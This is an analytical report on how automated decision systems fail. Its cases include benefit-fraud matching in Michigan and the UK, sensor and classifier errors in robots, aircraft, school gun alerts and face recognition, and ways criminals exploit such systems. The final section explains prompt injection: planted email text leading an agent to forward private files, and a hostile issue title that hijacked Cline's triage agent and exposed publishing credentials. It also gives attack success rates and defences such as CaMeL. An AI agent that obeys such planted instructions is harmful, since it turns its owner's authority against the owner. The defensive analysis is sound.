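The penalty was four times the amount of the alleged fraud, the highest in the United States. A person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000, which the state could take from wages and tax refunds. The agency's income from such cases increased a fund from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that accused people lost their homes and went bankrupt, and that some still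 failed credit checks years later.

MiDAS may have had the same problem with dates as Robodebt. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), when the state settled a federal lawsuit in early 2017, it agreed to obtain wage records that would let it assign earnings to a particular week. This suggests that some of the earlier records could not show whether a person had worked in the weeks for which she claimed benefits. But Charette describes findings apparently based on missing or corrupt data, and accusations against people who had never received unemployment benefits. The agency refused to explain exactly why the system failed, so nobody outside the agency can say how many accusations came from false records and how many from a bad rule.

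### MiDAS's error rates

Accounts of MiDAS give different error rates, mostly because they count different cases.

| Fraud findings | Number | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic findings in the agency's early review | 22,427 | 93% |
| All findings by algorithm alone, October 2013 to September 2015 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings with some staff involvement, same period | 22,589 | 44% |

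Carr gives the 93 per cent figure as the system's error rate, citing a newspaper report from January 2017, when the agency was still reviewing tens of thousands of cases. That figure is compatible with the 85 per cent rate for all 40,195 automatic findings if the early cases were part of that group. About 20,900 of the early findings were wrong, compared with about 34,200 in the full group. That leaves about 13,300 wrong findings among the remaining 17,768, a rate of 75 per cent. The rate for the full group is the better one to quote because the agency may not have chosen the early cases at random.

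The lower rate of 44 per cent does not prove that involving staff halved the error rate. Staff may have worked on different kinds of cases, and "some involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a brief look at the file. Even 44 per cent is a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. Across both groups, about 44,100 of 62,784 findings were wrong, or 70 per cent.

The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015 and has since repaid money it wrongly collected. Compensation for the other damage came much later and reached fewer people. In January 2024 a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants, or roughly $6,700 each before any deductions.

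### Child benefit and travel records in the UK

The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. With some exceptions, only UK residents can claim it. A parent may have no contact with HMRC between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years after a family has moved abroad. HMRC decided to find these families by matching its records with the Home Office's data on international travel.

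The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, shows that those data were incomplete and sometimes wrong. They came mainly from details that passengers give before they travel, so they included people who then cancelled. HMRC used only flight records, so a family could appear never to have returned if they flew to Spain and came home by ferry, or if they flew out of Northern Ireland, flew back to Dublin and drove across the border. A few records were wrong or attached to the wrong person.

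All the kinds of error described earlier occurred in this one exercise. A journey attributed to the wrong person is false data. A record of a cancelled flight correctly shows that someone planned to fly, but counting it as a departure misuses it. The missing ferry crossing made the record incomplete, and HMRC knew about this gap in advance. The Home Office had warned it that travel data alone could not establish where someone lived.

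During a pilot in 2024, experienced staff checked payroll tax records before contacting anyone, and ruled out people who still had a job in the UK. For the full exercise, which began in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC also noticed only after the exercise had started that the travel data now covered five years instead of one. Some parents then came under suspicion over an absence that had ended before their child was born.

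HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. The form it sent parents about travel to most of Europe had 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot. By the end of October 2025, HMRC had suspended payments for 23,794 claimants. It then stopped opening new enquiries, let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and brought back a simpler payroll check. The payroll check alone restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

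HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. If so, the system was not autonomous under the definition at the start of this report. But the staff worked from a list of matches without the check most likely to show that a match was wrong, so their approval added little protection.

John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave the latest official count in a letter to a parliamentary committee. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases. Around 14,400 of the claimants were eligible and 9,300 (39 per cent) were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 (90 per cent) were eligible.

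As in Michigan, the result depends on when the cases are counted. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (January 2026) reported that HMRC had found just under 5 per cent of claimants ineligible, with about 5,600 cases still open. HMRC generally settled the eligible cases first, and the later ones included many people who had not answered its letters and whom it deemed to have left the country.

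Even the final figures will contain errors in both directions. Some people who didn't reply may have been living in the UK all along, and HMRC has already reversed some decisions after claimants asked it to reconsider. But some people who confirmed their eligibility by telephone may have been living abroad. HMRC estimates that it saved £60 million through the exercise, so the exercise found many payments that should have stopped.

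HMRC backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of £63. It cites the low total as a sign that claimants had few complaints, but it offered compensation only to those who could show financial loss or distress. Many parents may have decided that a small payment was not worth the work of gathering more evidence.

HMRC restarted the matching in March 2026, with the payroll check back at the start and with ferry and train data included. It now gives people at least a month to reply before suspending payments, so eligible families who answer in time no longer lose their money. Of the first 650 or so new cases to close, almost half were ineligible, so the matches still flag many families who have done nothing wrong.

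### Why most accusations can be false

A matching program can classify nearly everyone correctly and still be wrong about most of the people it flags if the base rate is low, meaning that few of the people checked actually meet the condition.

Suppose an agency checks 100,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are fraudulent. Its test catches 90 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest claims. The test therefore flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest ones. Of the agency's 6,700 accusations, 4,900, or 73 per cent, are false.

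Each wrong flag is a false positive, a case that the system flags although the condition is absent. The false-positive rate in this example is 5 per cent, the share of honest claims that are flagged, while 73 per cent is the share of accusations that are wrong. The Conversation confuses the two measures when it gives Robodebt a false-positive rate of 83 per cent, which is the share of averaged debts that were false. Calculating Robodebt's false-positive rate would require the number of people the program checked who owed nothing, including those it did not bill. The published rates for MiDAS are also shares of accusations, not false-positive rates.

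If *p* is the base rate, *t* the share of fraud that the test catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of accusations that are false is

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Changing only the base rate makes a great difference to the same test.

| Base rate of fraud | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 450 | 4,975 | 92% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 73% |
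| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33% |

A company selling this test could truthfully advertise that it catches nine frauds in ten. But if 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, the test can wrongly flag no more than one honest claim in 490 if false accusations are to be at most a tenth of all accusations.

HMRC's pilot provides real figures for the same calculation. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and investigated 4,183 matches. It confirmed that 2,245 were ineligible, about 1.1 per cent of the sample. The other 1,938 either proved eligible or had a job in the UK. If nearly all unflagged claimants were eligible, the travel data wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent of eligible claimants. Yet 46 per cent of the investigated matches were wrong, because eligible claimants far outnumbered ineligible ones.

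HMRC also estimates that fraud and error account for 2.0 per cent of child benefit spending. This cannot serve as the base rate because it is a share of money, not of claims, and it includes other causes, such as payments for teenagers who have left school.

A second test helps most when it uses different information. Suppose the agency in the invented example applies another test, just as accurate, to the 6,700 flagged claims, and the two tests' errors are independent. The second test flags 1,620 of the fraudulent claims and only 245 of the honest ones, so the share of accusations that are false falls from 73 to 13 per cent, but the agency misses another 180 frauds. If the second test relied on the same faulty records as the first, it would repeat many of the first test's errors.

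The payroll check in HMRC's pilot was a second test of this kind, but much weaker. It removed 527 (27 per cent) of the 1,938 people whom the match had wrongly flagged, compared with 95 per cent in the invented example. Payroll tax records do not cover the self-employed, and a parent at home with a baby may have no job to record.

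## Sensors and classifiers that misread people

An HMRC official who doubted a flight record could look for a payroll record before stopping a payment. A robot arm or an aircraft's control computer may act on a sensor reading within a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for anyone to check it. The designers have to decide in advance what the machine should do when a reading might be wrong.

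### From a measurement to an action

A sensor measures something physical, such as the light that reaches each point on a camera's chip. A classifier, usually a trained model, turns the measurements into a score for each label its designers have given it, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. If the scores are *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, the usual formula for the probability of label *i* is

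exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)).

Suppose a robot that stacks boxes has two labels, and the object in front of it scores 5.0 for "box" and 1.5 for "person". The formula gives about 97 per cent for "box" and 3 per cent for "person". A further rule turns these probabilities into an action. Under the simplest rule, the robot acts on the more likely label and grips the object.

The 3 per cent can be trusted as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 3 in 100 of the scenes given that figure contain a person. The formula does not ensure this, because it turns any set of scores into percentages that add up to 100.

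A broken sensor can misread an ordinary scene, for example because its lens is cracked or its vane is bent. Errors can also occur when the sensor works but the scene is ambiguous. The classifier may have learned from many similar scenes, but the measurement fits more than one of them. At dusk, a worker crouching behind a carton may look almost the same on camera as a second carton. A classifier can also fail when a scene is unlike anything in its training data. If it has learned only from pictures of people standing up, it may label a man lying across a conveyor belt "box" with 99.9 per cent probability. Attackers can deliberately cause confident errors like this by altering an image.

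These faults need different remedies. A second camera can reveal that the first is broken, but low light at dusk will affect both. Waiting a moment or viewing the scene from another angle may resolve an ambiguity. Neither helps much with an unfamiliar scene, because the classifier still cannot recognise what a clearer image shows. It needs more varied training examples, or a separate check for measurements unlike those in its training data.

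A well-calibrated classifier can give an ambiguous scene a 60 per cent chance of being one thing and a 40 per cent chance of being another, and a sensible rule can use those percentages. If the sensor is broken or the scene is unfamiliar, the percentages may be wrong, so any rule that relies on them alone is unsafe.

### When a machine should stop

Let *p* be the probability that a person is in the way, *c* the cost of a needless stop and *h* the cost of striking a person. If the machine continues, its expected cost is *ph*. If it stops, the stop is needless only when nobody is there, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. Stopping is better when

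*ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to *p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

| Cost of a needless stop | Cost of striking a person | Stop if the probability of a person exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

If stopping for a box has a loss of 1 and striking a person has a loss of 100,000, the box-stacking robot should stop, even though the probability of "box" is 0.97. The expected loss is 0.03 × 100,000 = 3,000 for continuing and 0.97 for stopping. A robot that acts on the likelier of two labels is using the threshold in the top row, which is right only if striking a person is no worse than a short pause.

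The ratio of 100,000 may be too low. If a needless stop costs £1 in lost production, a struck worker counts as a £100,000 loss, whereas governments commonly value a prevented death in the millions. But the formula also assumes that stopping is safe and always prevents the injury. If stopping works only one time in ten, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 10,000), or about 0.01 per cent, which is still far below 3 per cent. If stopping is itself dangerous, as Uber feared when it delayed its car's emergency braking, *c* is larger.

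A classifier is much harder to trust at such a low threshold. If testers want to be 95 per cent confident that a certain kind of reading comes from a person less than once in 100,000 times, they need about 300,000 independent examples of that reading, none of them from a person, because 0.99999 to the power of 300,000 is about 5 per cent. If the classifier never puts the probability of a person below 0.01 per cent, even for an obvious box, the robot will stop at every box. Factories therefore commonly put a fence around the robot, with a gate that cuts the power when it opens, so that the robot stops for anyone who comes in without a classifier having to recognise them.

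### The packing-plant death in South Korea

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, gripped a man in his forties and crushed him to death. He worked for a company that installs such robots and was testing this one's sensor. Police initially believed the sensor had misidentified him as a box, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*.

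Within two days, a police official rejected that explanation. He said in Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* that security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. He added that it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box", because the machine was not very sophisticated. The local head of investigations likewise described it as a machine that simply moves boxes onto pallets.

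Police said the early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine, but they were still looking for defects. They had established that the robot's arms pressed the man against a conveyor belt and that he died of head and chest injuries. The explanation involving the box is plausible but not established, because it came from an unnamed official who was not authorised to speak.

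If he was right, the sensor correctly detected a box in front of it, so there was no input error to correct. The robot was programmed to grip a box when it detected one, without checking that nobody was within reach. A threshold for the probability that a person was present could not have helped either, because such a simple machine presumably did not calculate that probability. "Human error" is also an incomplete explanation. Testing a sensor may require the machine to be switched on, so its designers and the plant could expect someone to be close to it while it was on.

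South Korean statistics record 355 casualties from industrial robots between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths. In 187 cases the robot caught or pinched the victim. These figures do not show how often a sensor misread anyone, and some deaths have a simpler cause. Earlier in 2023, a woman died when a colleague accidentally started the robot she was cleaning. The Hustle reports that a stacking robot in California mistook Ana Maria Vital for a box in 2009, after she entered its cage to free a stuck box. The account gives no technical evidence for this, and the explanation of the Goseong case changed, so there is reason to be careful with the claim.

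### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it feel like the older models. MCAS depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wing loses lift. A small vane on each side of the nose measures the angle, but MCAS used only one vane at a time.

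When the reading was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. If the pilots countered this with the switches on their control columns, MCAS stopped. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, it started again.

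On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. In its final report (2019), Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the error to a replacement sensor that a repair company had miscalibrated. Mechanics had installed it the day before, and investigators could not establish that they had tested it properly. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly countered it, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

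The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely, but did not record this in the maintenance log. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had relied on incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond to a malfunction. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa. Its left angle-of-attack sensor soon showed about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the electric motor but could not move the stabiliser enough by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, while the NTSB and its French counterpart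 thought a bird had probably hit the sensor's vane.

In both crashes, the false angle was an input error. The software worked as specified, but the specification was also at fault because Boeing's design let a single sensor trigger a dangerous action repeatedly. After the crashes, US regulators required MCAS to compare the two sensors' readings and do nothing if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. They also limited it to one action for each high reading and required that pilots always be able to overcome it with the control column. The comparison alone would have blocked MCAS on both fatal flights.

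When two sensors disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Comparing them therefore helps only if the machine can safely do without the measurement. A 737 MAX can fly without MCAS, and a robot arm can usually stop. For measurements that an aircraft needs throughout a flight, engineers often install at least three sensors and reject one that disagrees with the others.

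Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence than it seems, because one cause can affect several of them. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false reading on one flight in 10,000. If their faults are independent, both will be wrong on one flight in 100 million. But if one fault in 20 has a cause that affects both, such as ice or the same calibration mistake, both will be wrong on about one flight in 200,000, or 500 times as often.

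In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions as it climbed out of Bilbao, so its computers rejected the third, which was correct. According to Germany's accident investigators, the computers pushed the nose down and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

### A gun alert that outlived its cancellation

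Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that searches images from thousands of cameras for objects that look like guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained safety staff review each alert and either validate or cancel it. They call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only for information.

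At 7.04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, Omnilert sent an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School who had a bag of crisps. By 7.06, two school safety officials and a member of the police department had reviewed the alert and cancelled it. At 7.17 the principal reported it anyway to the school's police officer, who called the local station because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen said in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that about eight police cars came and officers pointed guns at him.

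The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. The Banner, citing the findings of Maryland's Inspector General for Education, reported that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Someone closely examining an image of a hand on a phone screen can easily miss a new message.

The human reviewers therefore reached the right answer within two minutes, but this did not withdraw the alert from all fifteen people who had received it, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having them all use the Omnilert app, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district emphasised retraining. That may help, but a system that always showed the reviewers' cancellation to anyone opening the image would depend less on people's memory.

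The company blamed the software's error on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, but the inspector general's report says the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something near his hip. In either case, the scene seems to have been ambiguous, since nobody reported a broken camera and a small object in a hand can look like a gun.

School officials said Omnilert had worked as intended. This is reasonable if an alert is only a request for someone to look at the image, because the right threshold depends on the action that follows. Suppose missing a real gun is 10,000 times as bad as using a minute of a reviewer's time, and 50 times as bad as a needless armed response. Then an image is worth reviewing if the chance of a gun exceeds about 0.01 per cent, but armed officers should come only if it exceeds about 2 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent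 of Omnilert's alerts have required the police. Under these invented ratios, an unreviewed alert should not send officers, and one that reviewers have cancelled certainly should not.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it evaluates moving objects and not a person's race. This is weak evidence, because the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race either, yet it underestimated how ill Black patients were. A better test would compare how often Omnilert wrongly flags pupils of different races. That test would still not show whether the principal would have reported a group of white pupils, which the grandfather also questioned.

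### From a face match to a jail cell

Face-recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and looks for stored photographs with similar lists. In a large collection, some of the candidates it returns will probably be strangers who look like the person in the picture. If the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million, a search of 100 million photographs will return about 100 wrong people, even if the culprit is not in the collection.

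In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in the Fargo area of North Dakota. According to a lawsuit described in Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo used facial-recognition software to search for the face on one of the fake cards. The software returned a social-media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. Clearview AI supplied the software, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*.

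West Fargo's police gave the lead to Fargo's police, who had asked for it. Fargo's detectives then made a mistake unrelated to the software. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later said in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* that they had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched for the woman in the banks' surveillance pictures. Fargo detective Lucas Heck obtained a warrant, and officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting.

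She faced eight felony charges. Prosecutors dropped them on 24 December, after her lawyer produced bank records that supported her account that she was in Tennessee during the thefts. She had spent 163 days in custody, although Gulf News reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations.

The accusation was correct only if the face on the card was Lipps's and the woman in the bank was the person on the card. The search could provide evidence only for the first of these. A thief can put anyone's photograph on a fake card, as Zibolski acknowledged, so even a perfect match would not have shown who took the money. The detectives missed this because they made a false assumption about the surveillance pictures.

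West Fargo's police had the same lead in a theft of their own, but told MPR News (2026) that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. The two departments' other evidence may have differed, but the contrast suggests that the decisive fault was in how Fargo's police used the match. That is a reason not to describe the arrest simply as an AI error.

Lipps is suing Heck and the city for $10 million. She alleges that Heck did nothing to corroborate the match and that she did not look like the woman in the surveillance footage. The defendants deny breaking the law and say investigators did not rely on face recognition alone, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. They acknowledge that Fargo's police had no formal written policy or in-house training on face recognition. No court has yet decided the case.

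ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes an arrest similar to Lipps's, in which police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber, over a crime in a city he says he had never visited. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests that followed a face-recognition match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Estimating how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest would also require the number of searches.

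Fargo's police have since required unit commanders to approve each use of facial recognition, and only state or federal agencies may run the searches, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). The department's written policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), adds a monthly review of searches and their outcomes. Commanders could catch a mistake like the one that led to Lipps's arrest by asking which photograph investigators used for the search.

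Comparing the suspect's face with the surveillance footage would also have been worthwhile, but this check is weaker than it seems. The software picks people who resemble the photograph, so a detective may well see the same resemblance and take it for confirmation. Bank records do not depend on appearance, and in this case they were available before the arrest.

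## How criminals exploit autonomous systems

Whoever put a face like Angela Lipps's on a fake identity card probably did not mean to send her to jail, but other offenders do want a system to act against someone. They can often make it do so without breaking anything. They can plant false information, trigger a rule whose effect they can predict, or ask for something harmful that the rules allow. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) follows earlier criminologists in separating crimes with AI, crimes against AI, and crimes by AI. In real cases, these categories overlap. A thief who plants text for an AI agent to read is attacking the agent in order to use it against its owner.

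### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and entered it as the file for his debugging output. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

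Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. He concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, but could not indicate which it was using when it opened a file.

Prompt injection works in the same way. An agent that manages someone's email has the owner's authority over the mailbox. A stranger has no such authority but can send the owner a message containing an instruction. If the agent follows the instruction, it may use the owner's authority to forward private files to the stranger. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) draws this comparison and predicts that AI agents will produce enormous numbers of confused deputies.

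Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he could not have given it one for the billing file because he had none. This solves the compiler's problem because its programmers decide in advance which capability it uses for which purpose. In an ordinary AI agent, the language model makes that choice while reading input that includes the planted text. Capabilities therefore limit the damage but do not prevent the deception, since an agent with a legitimate capability to send email can still be tricked into sending the wrong email.

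Such an attack affected users of Cline, a coding assistant, in February 2026. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports, which anyone could file. On 9 February the security researcher Adnan Khan explained how an attacker could use text in a report's title to take over this agent and ultimately expose the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Eight days later, someone with stolen credentials published a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. According to Khan, someone else had found his test and used the method against Cline.

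Because OpenClaw is not malware, the known harm was limited to people losing control of their computers and having to clean them. But the offender could have installed something much worse.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people used prompt injection to try to take over agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 per cent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times. Participants try to cause harms such as leaking private data, destroying data and making unintended payments (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

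An attack's success rate per attempt understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, report results that Anthropic has published for repeated attempts.

| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
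|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan test | Not given | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, later Gray Swan test | Not given | 2.0% after 15 |

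The tests differ, so only the last two rows show progress from one model to the next. The setting also matters a lot, since Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment, but attacks usually succeeded in another.

Repeated attacks on Opus 4.5 were less effective than they would have been if every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success. In that case, an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰), but the actual figure was 63 per cent. Some of the scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, and trying again helped less in those.

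In browser tests, attackers had no success against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. In its system card, Anthropic counts resistance to prompt injection among the model's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8. The test result is strong, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent. Real attackers will also choose attacks that the testers left out. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

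Even a very low success rate can make an attack worthwhile for an offender, because text planted once may reach many agents. If a planted instruction works on one agent in 10,000 and a million agents read the page, about 100 owners become victims, and the offender did not have to choose or know any of them.

Most companies publish much less about prompt injection than Anthropic does. When VentureBeat compared safety documents in 2026, Anthropic had tested prompt injection in four settings. OpenAI had tested it in one, using known attacks, and Google had published no such test for Gemini 3, so the detailed rates for Claude do not mean that its rivals are safer.

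### Keeping planted text from choosing actions

Training a model to ignore planted instructions makes attacks less likely to succeed. Another approach is to design the agent so that the text it reads cannot determine which actions it takes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents a system of this kind called CaMeL.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Anna's last email. In CaMeL, one language model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address, find the report and send it. A second model reads the email, but it has no tools and can only return the address. Ordinary software then runs the program and records where every value came from. If someone has planted an instruction in the email to delete the user's files, the agent won't delete them, because the program has no step that deletes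 anything.

The planted text could still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore checks each action against security policies before carrying it out. For example, a policy might forbid sending a confidential report to an address taken from an email unless the recipient already has access. This is close to Hardy's remedy, because the system records whose authority is behind each part of an action. But someone has to write the policies, and the guarantee extends only to the cases those policies cover.

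On AgentDojo, a benchmark that VentureBeat describes as having 97 tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees, while the same kind of agent completed 84 per cent without them. The protection makes agents fail mainly when they can't plan a task before reading the material. A user who says "do whatever is on the list my colleague sent" wants the agent to follow instructions in someone else's text, so no design can both obey her and prevent that text from determining what the agent does.

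Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, recommends a simpler precaution. He considers an agent most dangerous when it can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send information out, so he advises owners to remove at least one of these. A program that summarises web pages can work without private data, but an email assistant needs all three, so researchers keep looking for defences like CaMeL.

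### Altered road signs

An offender can also plant a false input in the street. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (Bo, 2024), a chapter on criminal law, quotes a claim that stickers on signs and roads can make self-driving cars ignore speed limits and swerve into oncoming traffic. The evidence for ordinary roads is weaker than this suggests. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their classifier misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the frames filmed from a moving car. But they had trained the classifier themselves, and it was not controlling the car.

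Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) later tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on a particular function of a particular car, but overall the attacks succeeded much less often than laboratory results had suggested. One reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore stop the system from recognising it even once after it comes into view.

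### Trapping a passenger

A robotaxi stops for a person in front of it and stays there until the person moves, so anyone can hold the car and its passengers in place by standing in its way.

In January 2026, a man in San Francisco blocked a Waymo car carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Griffith (2026) reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that when the passengers called Waymo's support line, staff refused to direct the car away while someone was standing nearby and said the passengers would be all right with the doors locked. The passengers could not drive the car themselves. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, and the car drove off when he moved away.

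In May, two vandals attacked another stationary Waymo in the city while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. Barmann (2026) writes in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Watson spent about ten minutes inside while they shattered the windscreen. He couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. Waymo later refused to give him its video of the attack, saying he had no proper legal justification for the request.

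A Waymo spokeswoman called Fulop's experience very unfortunate but rare, and said that support staff had stayed on the phone throughout. No published count shows how rare such incidents are. Not every passenger wants the rule changed. Five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles and demanded that he open the door. He told Griffith that he had felt safe because a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet, and because the car's cameras were recording.

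These cases involve no input error, since a person really is standing in front of the car. The software also follows its specification, but the specification has no provision for someone who stands there to hurt the passenger. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should have tried to get away even if it risked hitting the attacker or a pedestrian.

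A general permission for autonomous cars to drive at people during an attack would be much worse than the present rule against it. The rule protects people like the child who ran out from behind a parked SUV in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to the company's statement in AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. A car with that permission would have to identify attacks correctly, and attacks are so rare that many of those it detected could be false alarms.

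Suppose that one in 100,000 of the people who make a robotaxi stop is attacking it, and that a classifier recognises 90 per cent of attacks and mistakes one in 1,000 innocent people for an attacker. In ten million stops, the cars would escape from 90 attacks and drive at about 10,000 innocent people, or 111 for every escape. Criminals could also exploit a rule that lets cars drive at suspected attackers, since two people could stage an attack to make a car drive towards a third.

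Waymo could help passengers without giving up the rule. A remote assistant who sees an attack on camera could let the car reverse slowly if the road behind it is clear. The car could also sound its horn, or let the passenger do so, and call the police automatically. None of this requires the car to move towards a person. These measures would not always free the passengers, but they could have helped Watson, who had no horn, and Fulop, who had to phone for help himself.

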